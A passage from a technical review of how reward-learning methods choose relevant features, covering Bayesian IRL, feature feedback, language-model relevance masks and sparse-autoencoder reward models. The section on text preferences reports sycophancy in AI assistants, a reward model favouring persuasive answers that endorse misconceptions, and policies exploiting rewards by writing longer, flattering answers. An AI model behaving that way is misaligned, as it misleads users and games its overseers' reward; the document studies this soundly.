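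Here β sets the overall variance of the reward and Λₖ is the relevance parameter of feature k. Suppose two states differ only in their distance to a police car, and that difference is 2. If that feature's relevance parameter is 1, the rewards of the two states have a correlation of e⁻², or about 0.14, so they can be very different. If the parameter is 0, the correlation is 1 and the two states must have the same reward.

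The algorithm looks for the rewards and relevance parameters that are jointly most probable given the demonstrations. The prior subtracts Σ log(1 + Λₖ) from the log probability. This penalty pulls Λₖ towards zero ten times as strongly at Λₖ = 0 as at Λₖ = 9, so it can remove weak features without shrinking strong ones much. But if every Λₖ approaches zero, the states become indistinguishable and the Gaussian process term grows without limit, so discarding every feature would maximize the objective. Levine and colleagues prevent this by assuming some noise in the feature values and adding a second term to the prior.

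In the coloured-object test, the largest pool of continuous features had 24 distances to objects of various colours, only two of which were relevant. The method kept performing well as the number of irrelevant features grew. With two colours and at least 16 demonstrations of eight steps each, its rewards worked as well as the true reward. On the simulated highway, when people supplied the demonstrations, it also came closer to the intended policy than the linear methods and FIRL did.

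Levine and colleagues chose these tasks to be hard for linear rewards, and expect ordinary maximum entropy IRL to do about as well when good features are already known. They tested feature selection only indirectly, by measuring how well the learned rewards worked in new environments. The method returns only the best value of each relevance parameter, so it doesn't provide inclusion probabilities. Near-duplicate features could still make its results misleading without any warning.

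### A prior over how many features exist

Choi and Kim's method, which needed four features where FIRL built 21, samples from a posterior over features. The user supplies yes-or-no conditions, and the method combines them into rules such as "on a highway and not turning right". The highway task has 31 conditions, and each can be required, negated or left out of a rule, so there are 3³¹ (about 600 trillion) possible rules.

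The prior on which conditions belong to which rules is the Indian buffet process. The first condition joins a random number of rules, α on average. The i-th condition joins each existing rule with probability equal to the number of earlier conditions in that rule divided by i, and then starts α/i new rules on average. With 31 conditions, the expected number of rules is α(1 + ½ + … + 1/31), or about four if α = 1, but the data can support more. A separate on-off switch for each condition can exclude it from every rule.

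The sampler starts with a set of rules and weights and repeatedly makes small changes. It may flip a switch, negate a condition, move a condition into or out of a rule, propose a new rule or adjust a weight. It accepts or rejects each change at random, with probabilities that depend on how well the resulting reward explains the demonstrations and how plausible that reward is under the prior. Over time, the share of samples that contain a feature approaches the feature's inclusion probability.

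Choi and Kim published the rules from the single most probable sample in a coloured-object test. The true reward was 1 near both of the first two colours, −2 near only the first, and 0 elsewhere:

| Weight | Rule |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | Near colour 1 and near colour 2 |
| −11.53 | Near colour 1 and not near colour 2 |
| −7.29 | Near colour 1, not near colour 2, and less than 9 cells from colour 3 |
| 0.51 | At least 9 cells from colour 3 |

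Colour 3 is a distractor, yet it appears in two of the four rules. Where the third rule applies, the second and third weights add up to −18.82, which is −2.2 times the first and close to the true ratio of −2. The distractor therefore helps correct a weight that is too small. The inclusion probability of colour 3 would show whether this was peculiar to one sample, but Choi and Kim don't report it.

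Their rewards were about as good as those from the Gaussian process method when the expert was optimal, and better when the expert acted at random 20% of the time. The Gaussian process method did slightly better on the highway task.

They also tested the method on 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis:

| Method | Turns predicted | Route predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL, all conditions | 80.3% | 42.8% |
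| Bayesian IRL, all conditions, most probable reward | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Choi and Kim, most probable sample | 86.2% | 48.4% |
| Choi and Kim, average over samples | 86.3% | 48.7% |

Building rules improved the predictions a little, but averaging over the posterior did almost no better than using the most probable sample alone. A single good estimate may therefore be enough for prediction, while the full posterior is more useful for finding which features are still in doubt.

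### What the probabilities cost

Sampling is slow because most proposed changes to the reward require solving the control problem again. With 31 conditions and four rules, one pass of Choi and Kim's sampler can require solving it about 300 times, and a run needs many passes. The Gaussian process method is mainly limited by the time needed to invert a matrix, which grows with the cube of the number of states used to represent the reward. Levine and colleagues reduce this time by using a subset of states, but they also need random restarts because the search can get stuck.

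*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) groups demonstrations from experts with different goals and infers a reward for each group. With 300 passes, the method found three or four groups, depending on the prior, when there were two. A run of 500 passes found both groups but took 134 seconds on a grid of only 100 cells with 16 features.

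They report that the 14 irrelevant features received near-zero weights, but their error figures cast doubt on how well the method recovered the rewards. With all weight vectors scaled to length 1, the average distance between the true and inferred vectors was 1.355, close to the 1.414 that separates two perpendicular vectors. One expert was supposed to like blue objects, but the default grid contained none, so demonstrations there couldn't reveal the weight on blue.

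Variational inference is faster because it replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution. The usual version, which Rodrigues and colleagues used, treats the weights as independent. *A variational Bayes approach to debiased inference for low-dimensional parameters* (2024) warns that this makes the results overconfident when features are correlated. For two features with a correlation of 0.95 and a bell-curve posterior, assuming independence understates the uncertainty in each weight by a factor of about 3.2. It also discards the information that one weight can be high only if the other is low, which a researcher needs to know about near-duplicate features.

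A missing feature is harder to deal with, because the probabilities cover only rewards that the pool can express. In the near-duplicate example, the apple had an inclusion probability of 0.52. If the pool had no feature for the laptop, the same data would give the apple a probability of 0.99. The robot would be almost certain that the user cares about apples, only because the correct explanation wasn't in the pool.

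Rodrigues and colleagues ran into this problem with the real survey answers. They used ARD to choose the terms and then refitted their weights without the prior. This model predicted 67.7% of held-out choices, compared with 64.4% for an earlier model built by hand. But the weight on the logarithm of the train fare was −2.637, with an adjustment of +3.282 for shopping trips, so in the model a higher fare made the train more attractive to shoppers. Both numbers were highly significant (p < 0.001). The researchers call the result "obviously wrong" and think the likely cause is that the pool had no term combining cost, trip purpose and season tickets. The error didn't show in the statistics, and the researchers recognised it only because they knew that people don't prefer to pay more.

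## Can experts or language models say which features matter?

In the Swissmetro study, the researchers recognised that the fare effect was wrong only because of what they already knew about travellers. Reward inference can also use such knowledge directly. The expert can say which features matter, or a language model can make an informed guess.

### What a direct answer adds

When the apple is beside the laptop in every scene, more data of the same kind can't show which one the user wants the cup to avoid, but asking the user can, because their answer depends on the weights differently than their choices do.

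Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, modelled such answers. They showed people two trajectories of a simulated car, asked which was better, and then asked which feature was most responsible for the preference. Their model gives feature f the probability

P(expert names f) = exp(β w_f d_f) / Σᵢ exp(β wᵢ dᵢ)

where w_f is the feature's weight, d_f is the size of the difference in that feature between the two trajectories, and β measures how reliably people answer. The formula suits features with positive weights. For a feature that the expert dislikes, the size of the weight should replace the weight itself.

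Suppose trajectory B is one unit further than A from both the laptop and the apple. An expert who cares only about the laptop, with weights (1, 0), and one who cares only about the apple, with weights (0, 1), both pick B with probability 0.731. Any number of such choices would therefore leave the odds between the two explanations unchanged. If the expert is asked which feature matters, and β = 2.5, a value from Basu and colleagues' simulations, the first expert is e^2.5, or about 12, times as likely as the second to name the laptop, so one such answer multiplies the odds in favor of the first explanation by about 12.

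### Naming features alongside a judgement

Basu and colleagues used seven driving features, including speed, distance to other cars and distance from the centre of the lane. In simulations with 20 different sets of true weights and up to 40 queries, adding the feature question brought the inferred weights closer to the true ones, even when the simulated users made mistakes. Ten students then answered 20 queries of each type. In new traffic situations, they chose the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time. But a query with a feature question collects two answers instead of one, so the study doesn't show that asking about features is better than spending the same effort on more comparisons.

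The comparisons also became more reliable. According to a small pilot study, people choosing between trajectories one unit of return apart would pick the better one about 83% of the time with comparisons alone, and 99.6% of the time when they also had to name a feature. One likely reason is that the algorithm chose pairs that differed in only a few features. It did this to make the feature question more useful, but such pairs are also easier to compare.

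Letting simulated users answer "I don't know" to the feature question also helped. In one test, it raised the probability the learner assigned to the true weights from 0.012 to 0.016. But that probability fell to 0.003 when the algorithm included a model of which questions users would skip. Basu and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suspect that their rule for choosing queries works badly with the more realistic user model.

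Gopalakrishnan and Soni (2020), in *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like*, tried feature feedback on a much larger pool of 200 yes-or-no features, each with a 10% chance of being relevant. Their running example was a service that learns which advertisements a person likes. The simulated user scored each item numerically, rather than comparing pairs, and named the features they liked or disliked. The model started with no features and added only those the user named, so it had to estimate about 20 weights instead of 200.

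Finding the relevant features in a pool this large takes a while. Each item had four features, so only about a third of items contained a relevant one, and showing the user every feature once would take at least 50 items. Gopalakrishnan and Soni therefore favoured items with features the user hadn't seen yet. When they dropped this rule, the model found fewer relevant features and its predictions got worse.

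The experiment added a lot of noise to the scores but none to the statements about features, which favours feature feedback. It also didn't include a version without feature feedback, so it can't show how much that feedback helped. The paper relies instead on earlier research on labelling text, where one method that used labelled features needed only a tenth of the usual annotations.

### Drawing conclusions from what people leave out

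A person who explains a choice by mentioning only some features suggests that the others didn't matter. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use this inference in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* to create extra training data. Suppose each mushroom has two features, and someone prefers a mushroom with values (0, 1) to one with (10, 2), mentioning only the first feature. The method swaps the second feature's values between the two mushrooms and adds a label ranking (0, 2) above (10, 1).

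The swaps remove the correlations that give distractors their weight. Each swap reverses the difference in an unmentioned feature and leaves the mentioned features unchanged. Across the original and swapped pairs, an unmentioned feature is therefore higher for the winner exactly as often as for the loser. In the earlier formula for a distractor's weight, (m₂ − r·m₁)/(1 − r²), m₂ and r are then both zero, so the weight is zero too.

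The method helps most when few features matter, because more features can then be swapped. The mushrooms in the main experiment had six features. If a person mentions only one, the other five can be swapped in 2⁵ = 32 combinations, counting the original, so one label becomes up to 32. If the person mentions three, the label becomes up to eight, and if all six matter, there is nothing to swap.

Peng and colleagues also asked people to compare the features one by one, for example by saying whether they preferred the colour of mushroom A or B. In simulations with one, three or six relevant features, combining these answers with the swaps gave more accurate rewards from fewer examples than ordinary comparisons. The gain was largest with one relevant feature. The method also did better in a flight-booking task with eight features, where people had described their preferences in their own words,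 such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features.

The main weakness is the assumption that unmentioned features don't matter. Suppose a traveller prefers a flight that is much cheaper and has one stop fewer, but mentions only the price. Swapping the number of stops between the two flights then cancels all the evidence in that answer that the traveller dislikes stops. An intensivist who mentions blood pressure but not the vasopressor dose would cause the same error. Peng and colleagues limit the effect by swapping values only within the pair that the person saw, instead of treating an unmentioned feature as irrelevant everywhere.

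They also tested the mushroom task on 36 people, with 12 answering each type of query. The results matched the simulations. People who compared every feature took longer and were more frustrated than those who only compared mushrooms. Those who also described the important features showed no significant increase in either, which is odd because they did everything the mushroom-only group did and wrote a description too. With 12 people per group, chance could easily explain this. The researchers also gave participants the reward functions, so the study shows that people can report what matters when they have been told, but not that they can work out what drives their own preferences.

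### Teaching a missing feature

People can name a feature only if it is in the pool or they can describe it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) lets people demonstrate a missing feature through feature traces, which are sequences of states along which that feature's value steadily falls. For example, closeness to a laptop falls as a person moves the robot arm away from it.

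To detect a missing feature, the robot estimates how well its current features can explain a person's push on its arm. If no weighting of those features explains the push much better than random, the robot asks for traces. It then trains a small neural network to give each state on a trace a higher value than every later state. It also trains the network to give the starts of all traces equal values, and likewise the ends.

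A few traces provide a lot of data, because every pair of states on a trace is a comparison. Ten traces of 39 states each, the average length in one experiment, give 7,410 comparisons and 90 ties. The longer study, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, found that with a real arm, four traces were enough to teach the height above the table or the distance from the laptop. A feature that penalised passing over or between two objects needed more traces.

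Bobu and colleagues compared this approach with deep IRL, which learns the whole reward from demonstrations with a neural network. When one of three features was missing, traces produced a more accurate reward for every amount of data they tried, although the demonstrations contained more states than the traces. This remained true when 12 novices gave the traces by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, while deep IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. But the advantage disappeared when novices taught every feature from scratch.

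Distractors can interfere with learning even a single feature. Moving the robot's hand away from the laptop also changes the positions of the joints, and often the hand's orientation. The network learned poorly when it received both positions and orientations, which the researchers attribute to spurious correlations. They solved this by giving it only positions for some features and only orientations for others, so somebody still had to know which kind of input was relevant.

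The novices also taught only features that the researchers had described to them. A person who stops a robot because something feels wrong may not know which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to demonstrate.

### Reasons attached to preferences

Hwang and colleagues, whose coloured cubes showed how badly a reward can fail when colour always goes with size, add a short reason to each preference label, such as "the cube is larger". Their method is called ReCouPLe. A language model with fixed weights turns the description of the task into a list of numbers θ and the reason into another list ψ. A neural network turns each trajectory into a third list φ of the same length, and the reward is θ · φ. ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it:

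φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ψ · ψ) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Training mainly aims to make the reward from φ∥ alone predict the preference and the reward from φ⊥ equal for both trajectories. A looser version requires only that the reason account for more of the difference in reward than everything else does. Another term keeps the whole reward from depending only on the reason.

Suppose each list has two numbers, with θ = (1, 1) and ψ = (1, 0), and the network gives the preferred trajectory φ = (0.5, 1.5) and the other φ = (0.5, 0.5). Their rewards are 2 and 1, so ordinary preference learning already predicts the label fairly well. But the direction of the reason contributes 0.5 to both rewards, and the whole difference comes from the second number. ReCouPLe penalises this and pushes the network to express the difference in the first number instead.

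However, the network can't learn from the reason alone what "larger" looks like. If the larger cube were red in all the data, the network could encode redness in the direction of the reason and still meet every training goal. In the experiments, the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, and the reason was the same in all of them, so only size could explain the preferences in every task with a single direction. Hwang and colleagues didn't report results for ReCouPLe trained on one task, so it is unclear how well reasons would work without this variation.

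The table shows how often the learned rewards ranked pairs correctly after the researchers swapped the colours. The networks received lists of state variables and 1,000 preference labels per task, and the figures for reasons are for the stricter version of ReCouPLe:

| Training data | Pick up | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences, one task at a time | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Preferences, both tasks together | 60.0% | 82.0% |
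| Both tasks, reasons for 25% of labels | 78.3% | 94.0% |
| Both tasks, reasons for 50% of labels | 76.7% | 94.7% |
| Both tasks, reasons for all labels | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| Both tasks, reasons in 16 different wordings | 86.7% | 96.7% |

Adding reasons to a quarter of the labels gave most of the benefit. The results are averages over three runs, so the small differences between the rows with reasons may be noise. With 2,000 labels per task, accuracy on the picking-up task rose to 91.3% with reasons and 69.3% without them.

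Simply training the network to predict the reasons as well raised accuracy on picking up only to 62.0%, because the rest of the reward could still use colour. With image input and four tasks, the stricter version was at least 96% accurate on every task after the colour swap.

The looser version did better when preferences had several reasons. In another test, the background colour always indicated which trajectory was preferred during training. After the researchers reversed the colours, an ordinary reward for a pushing task was right 23.3% of the time, the strict version 71.3% and the looser version 79.3%. The looser version's advantage fits its design, since two trajectories can differ in ways that matter beyond the one reason given.

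Hwang and colleagues generated all the reasons from the true reward. In the pushing task, they made the simulated users somewhat realistic by having them sometimes give a secondary reason, but no reason was ever false. They acknowledge that reasons from real people may be noisy or expensive to collect.

### Relevance masks from a language model

An instruction can do the same job as a reason. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, a study led by a different Hwang, use a language model to turn instructions into relevance masks, which are lists of zeros and ones marking the state components that a reward may depend on. The task is to hand over a mug of coffee, and the state has 19 components. These are the hand's position (3) and orientation (9), the positions of the person (3) and the laptop (3), and the height of the table (1). The method has four steps:

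1. A person demonstrates the task and adds an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop."
2. If the instruction is vague, as in "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggests what the person meant.
3. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the state, and returns a mask. For the laptop instruction, an accurate mask has ones for the positions of the hand and the laptop and zeros for the other 13 components.
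4. A neural network learns the reward from the demonstrations, with an extra penalty if the reward changes when a masked component does.

The penalty in step 4, called the masking loss, is

L_mask = Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |R(s with noise added to component j) − R(s)|

where mⱼ is 1 if the mask marks component j as relevant and 0 otherwise. The noise is a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the usual maximum entropy IRL loss plus λ times L_mask.

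One network learns the rewards for many users and takes the instruction as an additional input. The simulated users could like, dislike or ignore each of five features, such as distance to the laptop and the angle of the mug, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. To predict preferences equally well, Masked IRL needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a network that received the instructions but no masks.

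The masks were far from perfect. In the next table, precision is the share of components marked relevant that really were, and recall is the share of relevant components that the mask included:

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by a language model | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |

Almost half the components that the mask kept were irrelevant when instructions were ambiguous, and about a fifth were irrelevant even when instructions were clear. The clarification step recovered the intended meaning 76.4% of the time. GPT-4o produced the masks and GPT-5 produced the clarifications, so current models would probably do better. But if a demonstration moves away from both the laptop and the person, even a perfect reader can't tell which one "Stay away" refers to.

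The advantage also held on a real arm. Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences, and the researchers used each learned reward to choose the best of a fixed set of trajectories. The shortfall in true reward was 44.8% smaller with the language model's masks than with no masks, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks. Choosing from a fixed set is a much milder test than reinforcement learning, which could have found exploits like the spinning arm in Reacher. The masking loss covers only small changes around the demonstrated states, so a neural network could still respond to extreme values of a masked component.

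### Why deleting masked components does worse

The obvious way to use a mask is to set every component it marks as irrelevant to zero before it reaches the network. With perfect masks, this also beat the network without masks, but with the language model's masks it did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Hwang and colleagues think this is because a deleted component can never contribute to the reward, however strong the evidence for it becomes. That explanation works only if some masks removed relevant components, since keeping too many wouldn't cause this problem. Some masks may have done so despite the perfect recall for clear instructions, because that recall was measured on preferences about a single feature, while the comparison included preferences with up to five.

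If the reward is linear, adding noise ε to component j changes the reward by |wⱼ|ε. The noise averages 0.5, so the masking loss in each state is half the sum of |wⱼ| over the masked components. This is an L1 penalty on only the components that the language model labels irrelevant, whereas deleting a component is like making its penalty infinite.

The example with the apple in the corner, where the true weights are 1, 1 and 0, shows what this means. The data are again unlimited, and the penalty is 0.1 wherever it applies:

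| Method | Laptop | Person | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 on all three features | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.071 |
| Correct mask: penalty on the apple only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong mask: penalty on the person only | 0.871 | 0.771 | 0.214 |
| Wrong mask: person deleted | 0.438 | 0 | 0.938 |

A correct mask gives exactly the right weights at any penalty. If the mask wrongly marks the person as irrelevant and the apple as relevant, the penalty distorts the reward, but the data still keep most of the weight on the laptop and the person. Deleting the features that this mask marks as irrelevant makes the apple the most important feature. A penalty above about 0.44 would also remove the person.

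### How far to trust the answers

People may not know what drives their judgement. Basu and colleagues found in earlier work that people think they want a self-driving car to drive as they do, but prefer a more cautious one. Asking about two specific trajectories should be more reliable than asking for general principles, because the person can look at the difference. Checking the result against behaviour also helps, as Basu and colleagues did by letting people choose between the finished cars. If an expert says that g-force doesn't matter but consistently prefers flights with less of it, either the statement is wrong or g-force stands in for a missing feature, and a further comparison that changes only g-force can help decide which.

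Answering questions also takes time, and experts such as pilots and doctors have little to spare. The results with reasons for only a quarter of the labels suggest that an expert doesn't have to explain everything. Choosing the questions well also helps. In the October 2026 study by Merker and colleagues, the robot started from scratch on the neglected features and asked people to concentrate on them when comparing trajectories. In the most favourable simulated setting, the new starting point alone improved on standard preference learning by 30.8% when there were few questions. In a study with real users, the starting point and the request to focus on certain features each significantly improved the inferred reward, and each made the other more effective.

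Asking a person to focus on certain features can mislead the robot, because it treats the answer as depending only on those features. If the person is asked to consider the distance to the laptop but rejects an option because the cup is tilted, the robot will attribute the choice to the distance.

A language model has a different weakness, because it supplies common opinion, which this expert may not share. The filter in Merker and colleagues' earlier work has this problem, since it uses a language model to remove features before the robot asks for new demonstrations. For example, most people don't mind if a coffee cup passes over an apple. If the filter drops the apple from the robot's list for that reason, the robot will never ask about it, even when this expert does mind.

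Their later method makes it easier for evidence from the user to overrule the language model. It gives each feature that the language model considers irrelevant a bell-curve prior centred on zero, and the prior is narrower the more likely the feature is to be irrelevant. Suppose a robot gives a 5% probability to the user caring about the apple and 95% to the laptop. If one answer naming the apple multiplies the odds by 12, the probability rises to 39%. A second independent answer raises it to 88%, whereas a probability that started at zero would stay there however many answers the user gave.

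Masked IRL depends less on common opinion because each mask starts from something the user said. But the language model still has to fill in what the user left out, and it does so using assumptions about people in general.

*R-Align* (2026) found that when language models write out their reasoning before choosing the better of two answers, they sometimes make the correct choice for unsound reasons. A model's agreement with an expert's preferences is therefore weak evidence that it has identified the features behind them. A safer test is to change a feature that the model calls irrelevant and see whether the expert's preference changes.

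### Compared with an L1 penalty

An L1 penalty needs no questions, instructions or language model, so it is the natural method to try first. It may explain part of what the more elaborate methods achieve. In Peng and colleagues' mushroom task, the reward was linear, the researchers sampled the mushrooms at random, and in the sparsest version only one of six features mattered. These conditions are ideal for L1, but neither this study nor the ReCouPLe and Masked IRL studies included it, so there is no direct evidence of how much a statement of relevance adds to a good sparsity penalty.

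Asking which features matter should help most where correlated features cause errors in L1, as the apple did both when it was beside the laptop and when it was in the corner. A correct answer solves both problems. If the answer may be wrong, using it to adjust the penalties is better than using it to delete features.

To save the expert's time, a mild L1 penalty could first shorten the list of 30 jet features. A pilot could then answer questions about the discarded features that correlate strongly with the remaining ones, which takes less effort than flying new demonstrations to tell them apart.

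## How are features chosen when experts judge text?

An engineer can list 30 features of a jet's flight, but no one could list everything that might make one written answer better than another. Two answers can differ at once in accuracy, tone, length, layout, spelling and the number of jokes. Companies train language models on preference labels from people who compare answers, so they face the same question as in the coffee robot example, with far more candidate features.

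*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reward model. A language model reads a prompt and an answer and turns them into a hidden state, which is a list of several thousand numbers. A final layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of these numbers. The reward is therefore linear in its features, as in the coffee task, but here the features are unnamed and learned by a network. Training fits the whole model to preference labels with the Bradley-Terry formula.

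*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wants small classes and a liberal arts education, but Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet, and nothing in the Bradley-Terry model makes that a less plausible reason. Similarly, in chatbot data, length and flattery can predict approval without being what people want. A language model trained on a reward that favors them can then write longer and more flattering answers, much as the Reacher arm learned to spin.

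### A regression on 24 features

Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with their mistakes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants and investigated whether human preference labels had encouraged it. They used the language model Claude 2 to brainstorm features that might influence people's choices, merged those with similar meanings, and kept 24, including "truthful", "concise", "funny" and "authoritative". GPT-4 then compared 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset of human judgements about helpfulness, scoring each feature +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were equal.

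The researchers fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to these scores. Each weight had a Laplace prior centred on zero with a scale of 0.01, the value that gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. Despite its small scale, the prior shrinks the weights only slightly, because it is applied once while the likelihood includes 15,000 labels. It is equivalent to an L1 penalty of 1/(0.01 × 15,000), or about 0.007, on the average log-likelihood. As usual with samples from a Laplace posterior, no weight became exactly zero, so the regression removed no features. The researchers had already selected the features by cutting the brainstormed list to 24.

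The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, compared with about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was one of the strongest features, though truthful answers were also more likely to win.

Two features measured agreement, one with views the user had stated and one with views the user had implied. Their weights had a posterior correlation of −0.3, the strongest in the study. Sharma and colleagues warned that the separate effects might be unreliable and reported only the combined one. They also refitted the model on six subsets of the data, and again with some features left out. Agreement always ranked near the top, but authoritativeness sometimes ranked higher. Leaving out a listed feature is a useful test of how a missing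 feature might affect the results, although a real missing feature could be unlike anything on the list.

Another problem is that a feature's wording can cover both good and bad behavior. For one feature, GPT-4 had to judge which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". A vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas should get an answer that fits their preferences, but an assistant shouldn't confirm somebody's belief that the moon landings were faked. The feature covers both, so we can't tell from its weight which kind of agreement people rewarded.

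A separate experiment tested the reward model that had helped to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare corrections gave no details, so part of this may be a preference for fuller answers. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time.

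### What a sparse autoencoder does

A brainstormed list contains only what somebody, or some language model, thought of. A sparse autoencoder instead extracts candidate features from the hidden states. It is a small network with two layers. The first turns a hidden state z into a much longer list of activations f, and the second tries to rebuild z from them:

f = max(0, Wz + b)

ẑ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + c

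Each dᵢ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the activation fᵢ measures how much of that direction the text contains. The network learns W, b, c and the directions by minimising

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the error in reconstructing z. The second is an L1 penalty on the nonnegative activations, which makes most of them zero for any given text.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It can rebuild the state (1.41, 1.41) from 1.41 units of each of the first two directions, or from 2 units of the third. The activations add up to 2.83 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty is lower when the autoencoder uses the third direction alone. With many more directions than numbers in the hidden state, a direction can represent one recognisable thing, such as refusing a request,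 instead of a mixture. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

To find out what a feature represents, researchers collect texts that activate it strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. The autoencoder learns features that help it reconstruct hidden states. Its training uses no preference labels, so the features may not matter to anyone, and someone still has to select the relevant ones.

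### A small pool that people can read

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use autoencoders to explain preference data. They represent each answer by an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text, and train the autoencoder on the difference between the two embeddings in each pair of answers, so its features describe how answers differ. The pool has only 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active for an average pair. Larger pools gave more redundant features and hardly improved predictions.

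The researchers select features in two stages. In the first, a language model describes each feature after seeing five pairs that activate it strongly. Another model uses only that description to judge 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature unless these judgements correlate significantly with its activations. In the second stage, they test each remaining feature separately in a logistic regression that also includes the difference in length between the two answers. This is a filter with a correction for length, which stops "uses headings" from seeming to matter just because long answers tend to have headings. It doesn't correct for any other overlap between features.

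Of at most 160 features across five datasets, 47 significantly predicted people's choices. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* (2025) applied the same approach to six datasets and found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal.

The autoencoder's features predict less well than an ordinary reward model. Their AUC, averaged over the datasets, was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned from a language model with three billion parameters. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. A regression on the full embeddings did only slightly better than one on the 32 features, so most of the shortfall came from the embeddings. Movva and colleagues had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right.

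They checked the features against the explanations some annotators wrote for their choices. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This is decent evidence that the features describe something people notice, although people's explanations of their own choices are unreliable.

The pool can contain only differences that occur in the data. If both answers in every pair are formal, the labels can't show whether people like formality. In one dataset, 21 language models wrote the answers, which differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. In another, a single model was asked for answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content. Developers can check for such gaps before paying anyone to label the pairs.

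### Large pools for better rewards

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) start with much larger autoencoders published by other researchers. The pool must contain tens of thousands of features, since one of those selected is number 86,761. For each feature, they compare how often it is active in preferred and rejected answers. They keep the 128 features that lean most towards preferred answers and the 128 that lean most towards rejected ones. The reward model then measures how far the hidden state points along each of these 256 directions, and a small network turns the measurements into a reward.

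With about 1,000 labelled pairs for each dataset, SparseRM predicted preferences about truthfulness more accurately than all four ordinary reward models in the comparison, and beat most of them on two safety datasets. It trained less than 1% as many parameters. The next table, which gives accuracy in per cent, shows how little of this depended on the selection:

| Input to the reward | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
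|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Choosing the directions by how often they are active gave accuracy 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points higher than choosing them at random. Information about which answer people prefer seems to be spread so widely through the hidden state that almost any set of directions captures most of it. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected features are the ones people care about.

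Liu and colleagues argue that the benefit of selection appears later, when the reward model scores text newly generated by a language model. They used each reward model to filter such text and then trained the language model on what remained. Using the selected directions instead of the whole hidden state improved results by 1.2 points on safety, 0.9 on red-teaming and 0.3 on truthfulness. These gains are encouraging, but the two safety tests had 1,000 pairs each, so each score has a standard error of more than one point.

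Some of the selected features may also be stand-ins for what the experts value. One of the ten most prominent features for truthfulness represents negation or disagreement. The truthfulness questions are designed around popular misconceptions, so a correct answer often has to deny something. Rewarding denial would be a mistake on ordinary questions.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) build the autoencoder into the reward model. They cut a language model off halfway through its layers, insert the autoencoder's encoder there, and compute the reward as a weighted sum of the encoder's activations. The encoder has 16 times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions, or 65,536 for their largest model. For each answer, it keeps the 192 largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The method never permanently removes a feature, so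 every feature keeps a weight.

This model, called SARM, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer. An ordinary reward model nearly twice the size, from the team that published SARM's training data, scored 71.8. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one lowered SARM's score to 68.4, so the features contribute. For a smaller version of SARM, the score moved by less than two points when the feature pool changed from 8 to 32 times the length of the hidden state, or when the number of active features changed from 48 to 240.

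The weights make sense at first sight. A feature for harmful advice has a negative weight, and one for ethical considerations has a positive weight. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the weight of a safety feature, the rewards for safe answers to dangerous questions rose and other rewards hardly changed. This is an advantage over an ordinary reward model, where nobody knows which weight to change.

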